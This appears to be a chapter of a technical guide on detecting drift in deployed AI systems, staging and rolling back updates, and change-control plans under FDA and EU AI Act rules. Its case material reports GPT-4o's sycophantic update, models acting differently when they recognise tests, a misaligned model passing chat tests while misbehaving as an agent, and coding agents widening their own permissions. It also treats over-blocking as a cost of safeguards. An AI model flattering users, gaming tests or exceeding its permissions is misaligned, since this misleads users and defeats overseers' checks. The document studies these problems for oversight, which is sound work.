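Betting also works for comparing the current model with an archived one. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) give both models the same prompts and score the answers, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the difference. The researchers tried the test on three models whose safety training they had removed by further fine-tuning. The strictest form of the test raised false alarms less than 5 per cent of the time and, for one of the three models, detected almost 80 per cent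 of even the least altered versions within 2,000 samples.

The other form of the test ignores differences below a chosen size. A system that retrains continually will need that tolerance because it is certain to differ somewhat from the archived version. Each new version should be compared with the archived version rather than last week's, because many changes within the tolerance could add up to one that exceeds it.

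### Old inputs on the new model, new inputs on the old one

Staff can't tell from an alarm alone whether the assistant or its users changed. To find out, they can run both the archived and the current model on inputs from before and after the alarm. Suppose they get these violation rates.

| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Archived model | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Current model | 2.7% | 3.0% |

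Changing only the model adds 0.7 points on the old inputs and 0.8 on the new ones. Changing only the inputs adds 0.2 points with the old model and 0.3 with the new one. Most of the rise therefore comes from the model updates, and restoring the archived model would remove most of it. If the archived model had also reached 3.0 per cent on the new inputs, restoring it would not lower the rate.

Staff would need about 7,300 outputs in each cell to detect the 0.7-point rise reliably by Kaplan's standard of 2.8 standard errors. They would need fewer if the two models tend to fail on the same inputs. With this many outputs, a classifier will have to do most of the grading while people check a sample.

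The same comparison can locate a faulty update. If one of the 68 versions released before the alarm caused the whole rise, staff can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the fault and repeat, which takes at most seven comparisons. This search fails if many updates each contributed a little. The cause may also be outside the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the retrieval system, the tools, the user feedback loop and the refusal policy as other places where drift can start. Staff can swap these one at a time and run the same comparison.

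Some new inputs have no old counterpart. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares performance on the kinds of input that occur both before and after the change, and counts the effect of the rest separately. If users start asking the coding assistant about a language that didn't exist when staff archived the model, the archived model's failures on those questions are weak evidence of whether the updates did harm.

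Replaying a conversation is also harder than replaying a single question, because the user's later messages were responses to the old model. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying real conversations with a candidate model before its release. According to a summary of this work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, the method's predictions for GPT-5.4 were compared with later rates of misbehaviour in real use. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for deliberately difficult prompts.

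Agents that use tools were the hardest case for replay, because their behaviour depends on files and other things that have changed since the original conversation. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) analyses a related problem. In a replay, the new model reads evidence that the old one chose to collect, so it may do well even if it would have looked in the wrong place itself. The remedy is to run some tasks from start to finish with the new model and measure how far off the replays were.

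Even a perfect replay can't show why the inputs changed. The retailer's customers may have started writing "faulty" because a supplier shipped bad kettles or because the assistant rewards the word. To distinguish between these causes, the retailer can keep a randomly chosen group of customers on the archived assistant. If both groups' messages change equally, the cause is probably outside the system. If messages change only among customers using the updated assistant, that points to the updates. Customers who talk to each other will blur the difference between the groups, so assigning whole regions is better than assigning individuals.

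### How much drift has anyone measured?

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for agents, the Agent Stability Index. The index combines twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 means no change. Response consistency makes up 30 per cent of the index, tool use 25 per cent and coordination between agents 25 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in. An agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, and the agent counts as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

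Rath reports that in 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 50.6 per cent in drifting systems compared with 87.3 per cent in stable ones. The simulation's parameters determined which answers counted as correct. Rath's finding that drift accelerates may only reflect how the simulation works, and the very small p-values don't make it evidence about real agents.

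The index is also poor at detecting drift. The rate of human intervention makes up only about 7 per cent of it, so if that rate went from perfect to the worst possible value, an index of 0.94 would fall only to 0.87. Kaplan had the same problem with real models. The average over seven kinds of behaviour hardly moved, although some of them had clearly shifted. An agent that improves will also look unstable by this index. Operators could still use Rath's list of measures, but with a separate test for each one that matters.

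Measurements of real models cover shorter periods. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its October tests of ChatGPT-5 with another benchmark's results from mid-August, both through the developer interface. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October, the ratio had reversed. A different team ran each set of tests, which might explain some of the difference, but ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times.

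*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found smaller changes. Over 25 days, most of the chatbots changed their scores for presidential actions by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the usual gap between chatbots on the same day. The chatbots could search the web in the weeks before an election, so some of the change may be a response to the news.

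*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) studied agents that adapt to an evaluator's verdicts. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, it measured a strong coupling effect in May and none in June. The study checked that the protocol and model name were the same, and attributes the change to an unannounced model update. That is plausible, but the June effect was exactly zero in all eight repeats, which could also come from a fault in the experiment.

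The memory experiments described earlier remain better evidence about agents because they compared the same agent with and without its notes. Together, these studies measured changes in hosted models over weeks and in agents over a few rounds to several hundred steps. Rath's projections for teams of agents over 3 to 18 months go well beyond anything these studies measured.

### When the baseline stops being independent

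Retraining a monitor along with the model can hide drift, as in the earlier example of the retailer's improved classifier. Li's remedy is to have the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled answers, called anchors. The assistant can't affect these answers, so if their scores shift, the judge has changed.

In Li's experiments, the judge scored one of 200 anchors after every five items. When Li replaced the judge with a newer and slightly more lenient model, the anchor scores revealed the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product appear to get worse. On the first dataset, the method correctly attributed the lower scores to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. But the anchors have to react faster than the main alarm. With only 50 anchors and one scored every 20 items, the method wrongly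 attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs where the only change was an artificially harsher judge.

Test prompts can also leak into the training data if the system logs test runs as ordinary traffic, or if somebody fixes a failed test by training on it. The model then improves on the frozen set but not elsewhere. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which training on prompts that merely resembled the tests had a similar effect. After safety training on chat-style questions, a misaligned model looked well behaved in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Staff should tag test prompts so that the training pipeline can exclude them. They should also write new questions of the same kind for each major check, since a model that does much better on the old ones was probably trained on them.

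Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI says this has already influenced alignment test results. Kaplan had two language models rate how much each question looked like a test. The most test-like questions showed no less drift than the others, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem. Prompts from real traffic give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but they can't cover situations that haven't occurred yet. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, and that it paused access as a result.

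Test settings can also hide drift. Kaplan fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that were subtly harmful, and then measured how often the model declined to seek extra resources or power for itself. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct answers.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
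|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, the model passed the test if it reasoned first and failed badly if it didn't. Its internal activations had shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, so the drift was present even when the model passed. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. If they tested the model only with reasoning on, the drift could first show up when someone changes that setting, without any retraining. Staff should therefore run the frozen prompts under every setting that customers might get.

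## Releasing updates in stages and undoing them

Frozen test prompts only find faults that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI did not test for flattery before it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. After the update, ChatGPT praised nearly everything people told it. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. Because of this flattery, OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

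### How a flattering model passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff build such updates by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them into one model. This update changed how the model used memory, newer data and user feedback, and added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

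Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose a flattering answer loses 0.30 on the primary reward, and three changes add 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10 to its score. One or two of these changes add at most 0.25, which is too little to offset the loss. All three add 0.35, which is enough, so only a test of the combined model could reveal the problem.

The combined model went through several checks, including an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with those of users on the old one. The test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that users preferred the combined model, which staff called HH, and were more likely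 to come back to it daily.

But training had just rewarded the model for earning approval, so high approval in the test mostly confirmed that the training had worked. Suppose users approve of 30 per cent of plain answers and 60 per cent of flattering ones. If an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10 to 40 per cent, overall approval rises from 33 to 42 per cent. Testing the update on more users would measure this nine-point rise more precisely, but it would not show that flattery caused it.

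The other numerical checks did not test for flattery. The offline tests covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, and the safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users. Only the expert testers noticed anything, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. According to both accounts, OpenAI gave the user data more weight than the testers' doubts.

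The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. It began the rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid introducing new faults. The prompt change was quick to make but had a weak effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does.

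OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. An older version would have been less flattering but worse at mathematics, science and coding. Each update had changed both tone and ability, so OpenAI couldn't undo the changes in tone without also losing the gains in ability.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help, since someone rating a single answer may not notice that every answer contains praise. But HH had also done well on daily return visits, so approval measured over a longer period can still favour flattery.

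Dropping the thumbs reward wouldn't remove all flattery either, because a model can become flattering before it receives any user ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. Sycophancy rose between the first stage and the last in every family, but training on preferences added little or nothing. Some forms, such as validating the user, jumped earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. None of these models was trained on ratings from users of a mass product, so the result doesn't refute OpenAI's diagnosis.

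### Overshoot or changing tastes?

For GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. These figures need outside confirmation because the model was trained on such a score. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* provides some, reporting that in the chat interface ChatGPT-5 flattered less and pushed back more than ChatGPT-4o, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

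Some users then complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI has since adjusted ChatGPT's tone many times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record these changes, and BGR's *AI Personality Changes* covers the one on 15 August.

| Date | Change to ChatGPT's default tone |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Less flattering (GPT-5) |
| 15 August 2025 | Warmer, with remarks like "Good question" |
| 12 November 2025 | Warmer and more conversational (GPT-5.1) |
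| 22 January 2026 | More conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March 2026 | Fewer caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March 2026 | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe" |
| December 2026 | Uses people's names again |

A loop overshoots when staff correct past a target that hasn't moved. A change of direction alone doesn't prove overshoot, because the target may have moved if users' tastes changed, different users complained, or the company wanted something else.

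ChatGPT's use of names is a clear case of overshoot. In September 2026, users complained that ChatGPT began nearly every response with their name, and OpenAI instructed the model to do so less often. After the release of GPT-6.2 in late November, users found that ChatGPT no longer used their names unless they asked. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who admitted that the company had "overcorrected".

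Warmth is harder to judge. The February change came only 19 days after one in the opposite direction, so it looks like a correction of a correction. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*, the previous version could sound overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. When it announced GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI (2026) also said it was working to address "overly cautious or preachy responses".

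Warmth, flattery and caution are separate qualities, and OpenAI said that its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy after it made the model warmer in August. Some users had objected to flattery in April, while others missed GPT-4o's warmth in August. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) addressed these differences by offering a choice of styles, including Friendly, Candid and Efficient, which is sensible when no single default can suit everyone.

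OpenAI's aims had also changed. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. So some of the later warming was probably deliberate.

Running the same questions on every version would help separate these explanations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) did this for three generations of Google's Gemini models, whose average sycophancy scores were 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. The score rose a little and then returned to roughly its starting level, rather than falling below it as it would have after an overshooting correction.

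There is also little sign that approval is pushing the whole industry towards more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend in sycophancy. In their experiment with 1,500 people, participants found a model less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers prompted it to be much more sycophantic than usual. Since A/B testers had preferred HH, approval may rise with flattery up to a point and then fall. Flattery would then stop increasing before it reached every answer, though it might already have done harm.

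### From shadow running to full release

The retailer can learn from HH when it releases its next monthly assistant. It should start with shadow running, in which the new assistant receives copies of live conversations and writes answers that no customer sees. Software has to simulate the assistant's actions so that no trial refund is actually paid. Staff should test the complete update this way. If it fails, they should retrain it with a different change left out each time to find the cause. But shadow running, like a replay, can't show how customers would respond to the new assistant.

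The next step is to give the new assistant to a small random share of customers. The size of that share depends on what staff need to detect. Distinguishing a violation rate of 40 per 10,000 from 20 per 10,000 takes about 11,700 checked answers in each group, using the earlier threshold of 2.8 standard errors. If the assistant writes 100,000 answers a month, 1 per cent of customers would take almost a year to produce that many, 10 per cent about five weeks, and 50 per cent about one week. A 1 per cent release is still worthwhile for catching gross faults, because a fault that affects one answer in fifty would appear about five times in the first week.

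The first stage also has to test what later customers will get. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 went to paying users on 7 October 2026 and to free users from the next day. Paying users received GPT-6 Sol and free users received a different model, GPT-6 Luna, so even a much longer first stage would have revealed little about Luna. OpenAI may have tested Luna on smaller groups beforehand.

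The random group of customers kept on the old assistant to help trace drift can also serve as the comparison group for the release. It might be a tenth of customers once everyone else has moved. Letting customers choose the old assistant wouldn't create a fair comparison, because people who seek out an old model differ from those who don't. It does give customers time to adapt, as when OpenAI kept GPT-5 available to paying subscribers for three months after releasing GPT-5.1. Each group also needs its own shared notes, or the new assistant's lessons will reach the old one.

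### Rules for stopping

Before they see any results, staff should write down which results will stop the release, since people who have spent a month on an update will find reasons to excuse a bad figure. OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitors detected an increase in content flags. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, so a check of answer length alone would have missed the problem.

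The retailer's rules might look like this.

| What staff find in the group with the new assistant | Response |
|---|---|
| One message containing another customer's address | Return everyone to the old assistant at once |
| Readers find clearly more forbidden promises than in the comparison group | Return everyone to the old assistant |
| Audits find clearly more legitimate refunds blocked | Keep the release at its present size until staff find the cause |
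| Two testers independently describe the same odd behaviour | Hold the release until somebody has built a test for it and run it on both assistants |
| Approval rises, but the share of problems solved does not | Hold the release while testers read the best-rated answers |

For the second and third rows, a test that stays valid no matter how often staff check it will limit false alarms. Each row also needs a named person who can act on it without calling a meeting.

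The fourth rule would probably have delayed HH. After the rollback, OpenAI made a similar commitment to block launches over behaviour problems based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good. Under the last rule, an unexplained rise in approval counts as a warning. Low approval ratings can still stop a release, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but high ratings shouldn't be enough to justify a release if the assistant trained on them.

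After the full release, staff should wait before training on the new assistant's data or releasing another update. The wait should last as long as the slowest important signal takes to arrive. The problem with HH became clear two days after OpenAI completed its rollout, but OpenAI had the advantage of hundreds of millions of users and very public complaints. If customers usually claim a promised refund within three weeks, the retailer should wait about four. Together with the earlier stages, this wait makes monthly retraining impossible, and a release every two or three months would be more realistic. Staff can still make urgent fixes by changing the assistant's instructions.

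### What a rollback leaves behind

In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) counts the model's parameters, human behaviour, institutional norms and the processes that generate data as part of a system's state. Rolling back the model restores only the parameters.

Restoring an old model doesn't remove the memories saved since it was replaced, which is the most obvious gap in a rollback. The old model can then read notes that its flattering successor wrote. HH came with a change to when ChatGPT saved memories, and OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. The retailer should label every note with the version that wrote it. After a rollback, it can block the assistant from reading the suspect notes, then delete them or have the old assistant write new ones from the original conversations. It should do the same with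 anything the assistant has since derived from those notes.

The withdrawn assistant also leaves behind training data. If it served everyone for ten days, about a third of that month's conversations and ratings came from it. Staff should exclude this data from training but keep it for testing, since it contains real examples of the fault. They should also restore the earlier version of any classifier or reward model that has already learned from it. Some components learn continuously, without scheduled retraining, such as the GPT-5 router, which chooses a model for each question and learns from signals such as users switching models. Restoring an older model behind such a router would not undo what the router had recently learned.

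Restoring an earlier assistant can cause trouble if the thresholds have adapted to the newer one. Suppose the new assistant made more forbidden promises and the nightly program lowered the message filter's threshold by eight points in response. In the earlier example, each point changed the rate by two promises per 10,000 conversations. After staff restored the old assistant, the filter would let through about 4 forbidden promises per 10,000 conversations instead of the tolerated 20, but it would also block many more refunds that the company owes. To avoid this, staff should save the model, instructions, classifiers, thresholds and targets together and restore them as a set.

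Developers can also use a complete saved configuration to find accidental changes. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings and unintentionally shortened a third, which it restored on 4 February. Comparing all the settings before and after the change would have exposed the mistake on the first day.

Restoring an earlier version of a system doesn't restore its users' habits. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users lost a working routine and others felt they had lost a companion, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. By January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. These attachments had formed over many months, so a few days of HH would have left much weaker ones. An operator can give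 notice, explain what has changed and offer a transition period. The retailer should also honour the refunds that its withdrawn assistant promised. Asking for a photograph is still the remedy for customers who have learned to write "faulty".

Rolling back an update can't undo some kinds of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporting doesn't link each case to a particular update, and many people kept using GPT-4o long after HH was withdrawn. Where such harm is possible, a fast rollback can't make up for releasing an update to many people in the first stage.

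After a rollback, staff can measure what remains to be undone by comparing returning customers with the comparison group, who never used the withdrawn assistant. Suppose everyone is back on the old model, but readers find 30 forbidden promises per 10,000 conversations among the returning customers and 20 in the comparison group. Something other than the model must account for the difference. If removing the withdrawn assistant's notes lowers the rate from 30 to 22, the notes caused most of the difference, and staff can look for the rest in the thresholds and in what customers have learned to write.

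## Setting in advance which changes a system may make

The retailer can release a new assistant, or restore an old one, whenever its staff choose. The maker of a medical device has less freedom, because the regulator authorised the version that the maker tested, and retraining produces a version the regulator has not reviewed. Requiring a new authorisation for every update could delay improvements for patients by months, but if no update required one, hospitals would soon all be using software that differs from the authorised version.

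A predetermined change plan avoids this choice for changes the developer can foresee. Before release, the developer describes which changes the system may undergo and how staff will check each one. Approval then covers the plan as well as the system.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans for devices that use AI. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. Suppose a device marks possible tumours on chest X-rays, and its manufacturer wants to adapt it to new brands of scanner.

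The first part describes the planned changes. The description has to be specific enough for readers to tell which changes it rules out, so "retraining on images from two further makes of scanner" is usable but "improving accuracy" is not.

The second part is the protocol, which sets out how the maker will develop, validate and introduce each change. It might require the retrained device to find at least 90 per cent of tumours in images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The protocol should also fix the number of test images, because with only 200 tumours, a device that really finds 87 per cent of them would still pass about one time in eight.

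The third part assesses the impact of the changes. Training on images from the new scanners could make the device worse on the old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training chapter on AI systems that process personal data, describes this as a risk of updating a model on new data without retraining it from scratch. The maker should therefore repeat the test on images from the old scanners.

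The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. According to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a law firm's summary of the December 2024 version of the guidance, the maker can then introduce the significant changes described in the plan without getting separate authorisation for each one. Some changes still need a new application, and according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, the 2025 guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which. An early device with such a plan is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It helps nurses and other non-specialists take ultrasound images of the heart.

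### Planned and unplanned changes in the EU

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, education and credit decisions, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The retailer's assistant is probably not high-risk. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats a customer-service agent as high-risk only if it contributes to decisions such as those on credit or insurance. But software that ranks the retailer's job applicants is high-risk.

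Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in this assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

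Under Article 43(4), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them in advance. The recital also calls for a new assessment after an unplanned change that "may affect" compliance, which is stricter than the definition of substantial modification, where the change must actually affect it. Providers would be wise to follow the recital, since they often can't know a change's effect until they have tested it.

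CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, applies these rules to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

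- The retailer retrains the software on the latest twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the settings page that the vendor supplied.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

The answer depends largely on what the first assessment covered. CERRE also lists filters, guardrails and safety thresholds among the parts that can affect compliance when changed. So if a high-risk system had a nightly threshold program like the retailer's, its provider should include that program in the plan even if nobody retrains the model.

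The biggest difference from the American system is who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale, whereas under Article 43(2), providers of hiring tools and most other listed high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to draw this first assessment. A provider could write a plan wide enough to permit almost anything, and an authority might examine it only after something had gone wrong. The best protection is to require test results for the edges of the permitted range as well as for the version on sale.

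### Feedback loops and monitoring after sale

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. A hiring tool that learns only from the people it selected is a clear example.

The wording of Article 15(4) fits other loops less well. Training on approval can make a system more flattering without producing what most people would call bias. It is also debatable whether a system with a fixed model counts as one that keeps learning when a program adjusts a threshold around that model. Providers shouldn't treat the article as a complete list of the loops they need to control.

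Measuring bias often requires data that companies may not normally use, such as applicants' ethnicity or health. An amendment from July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, lets providers and users of AI systems process such data as an exception, to detect and correct bias. It gives particular weight to cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, is inadequate for the purpose, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

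Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use, and to check that it still complies. They must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The 2026 amendment dropped the planned compulsory template and instead requires the European Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. It makes sense to write the monitoring plan and the change plan together, because a limit on change works only if someone collects the measurement it refers to.

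The same amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties.

| Rules | Date from which they apply |
|---|---|
| Definition of substantial modification (Article 3) | 2 February 2025 |
| Planned changes (Article 43(4)) and monitoring after sale (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk classification and requirements, including Article 15, for uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

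The second row has little practical effect yet, because Articles 43 and 72 concern high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

Under the amended Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, operators of systems already on the market when the duties begin must comply only if the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A company could therefore release a hiring tool in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and avoid the new duties. This gives companies a reason to freeze their systems and to call every update minor. The amendment doesn't specify whether monthly retraining counts as a significant design change.

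Providers also have little official help with setting limits. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it concerns quality management. CERRE reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### When no single step is a modification

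A recruiting agent might choose among documented tools to read applications. Nannini and colleagues would not count this as a modification, provided that the assessment covered it. If the agent also retrains on recruiters' decisions and nobody planned for that, they would treat the retraining as a possible substantial modification. The hardest case is an agent that changes without any update, for instance by writing itself notes. It might record that one manager seems to prefer applicants without career breaks, then apply that preference to other vacancies. It would then disadvantage people who took time off to raise children.

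European product law depends on identifying a specific event. Under its general handbook, the Blue Guide, changed software counts as a new product if the change alters its function or performance in an unanticipated way, the change alters the hazard or raises the risk, and the company makes the changed product available. Nannini and colleagues argue that gradual drift doesn't fit this test, partly because the company may never make the product available again. Article 43(4) of the AI Act removes that difficulty for high-risk AI, since the duty to reassess applies even if the same customer keeps using the system. But the provider still can't tell from Article 43(4) when the accumulated drift became a modification.

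Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers can't lawfully sell high-risk agents whose drift they can't trace, because they couldn't show that the agents still comply. When they wrote in April 2026, the duties were due to begin that August, but for new systems they now begin in December 2027 at the earliest. The argument is persuasive as a point about evidence, because a provider with no record of an agent's drift can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones, such as a change in tone that may not affect compliance.

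Nannini and colleagues propose saving the agent's tools, memory and policies at regular intervals, comparing its behaviour with the assessed version, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a set threshold. They cite Rath's simulation as evidence that behavioural drift is measurable, but this is weak support. Saved memories contain personal data, and they report that Spain's data protection authority wants agents to keep each user's memories separate, with strict retention periods and a way to erase them. A provider could keep the test results for each saved version permanently but delete the memories after a few months.

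As in the drift tests, the threshold should limit how far the system moves from the approved version, not from last month's. If a plan instead lets each monthly version make up to 10 per cent more errors than the one before, the error rate after a year could be 3.1 times its original level (1.1 to the power of 12), even though every version passed. If updates moved the rate up or down by 10 per cent at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the rate would typically end up within about 40 per cent of where it started. A feedback loop is more dangerous because it can push every update in the same direction.

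To catch such accumulation, CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification under the AI Act. It otherwise wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, which suits the technology companies among its members, some of which supported or contributed to this series of papers. CERRE's suggestion is more notable because the periodic check would add to those companies' work.

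Limits on one system can also fail to prevent harm to another. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another monitors patients afterwards, with more sensitive alarms for those the first rated high-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer data, as its change plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But if some patients' ratings drop from high-risk to low-risk, their alarms become less sensitive, and the second vendor never tested its system with the new ratings. The first vendor's plan should name the systems that use the risk estimates and require their operators to test each update before it goes live.

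### Freezing, bounding and tightening

The simplest way to keep a system's behaviour in line with what was approved is to freeze the system between reviewed releases. This suits a system whose errors are dangerous and whose surroundings change slowly, since a frozen system can't adapt to those changes. The freeze has to cover memory, prompts and thresholds as well as weights, and a company that rents a model may not be able to stop its supplier from changing it.

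A system that may change within a tested range, as the FDA's plans allow, can respond to drift, but the range is only as reliable as the measurements used to set it.

Another option is to let automatic changes make the rules stricter but never looser. *KYA* builds this into its supervision software for agents, where a customer organisation can add restrictions to the platform's defaults but can't remove any. A false or malicious signal then can't weaken the safeguards through this route. Such a rule would also have stopped the coding agents from turning permission for one chore into a standing permission to skip confirmation.

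The rule protects against excessive permission but not excessive refusal. In KYA, an agent's action needs permission from three separate layers. If each layer of such a system wrongly blocked 5 per cent of legitimate actions, independently of the others, the system would block about 14 per cent of them.

Over-blocking also builds up over time, even if the assistant doesn't change. The retailer's nightly program has a correction size kg of 0.3 and a target of 20 forbidden promises per 10,000 conversations. The true rate is 20, but chance pushes the count above that on many nights. A program that can only tighten corrects for each high count and never reverses those corrections after low counts. The table shows the program's average course if each point on the threshold prevents two forbidden promises and blocks another 30 legitimate refunds.

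| Nights | Forbidden promises per 10,000 | Points by which the threshold has fallen | Extra legitimate refunds blocked per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 1 | 30 |
| 17 | 16 | 2 | 60 |
| 50 | 14 | 3 | 90 |
| 180 | 12 | 4 | 120 |

Anyone looking only at forbidden promises would see steady improvement. The earlier audit put wrongly blocked messages at about 125 per 10,000 drafts, so at one draft per conversation, the program would nearly double that number in six months. Ignoring errors of up to 9 slows the process, but chance alone still produces a count above 29 about once every six or seven weeks, and each such count permanently tightens the filter.

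Expiry dates fix much of this. If every automatic restriction lapses after 14 nights unless a person renews it, the rate settles at about 17 and the program blocks about 40 extra legitimate refunds per 10,000. The threshold can then loosen, but only back towards a setting that staff have already approved. Tightening without approval is still useful in an emergency, when waiting would let a known fault continue overnight.

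### A change plan for the retailer's filter

The retailer doesn't need official approval for its message filter, but it can write a plan for the same reasons. Its plan combines a tested range for routine changes with temporary restrictions for emergencies. The compliance manager approves the plan before release.

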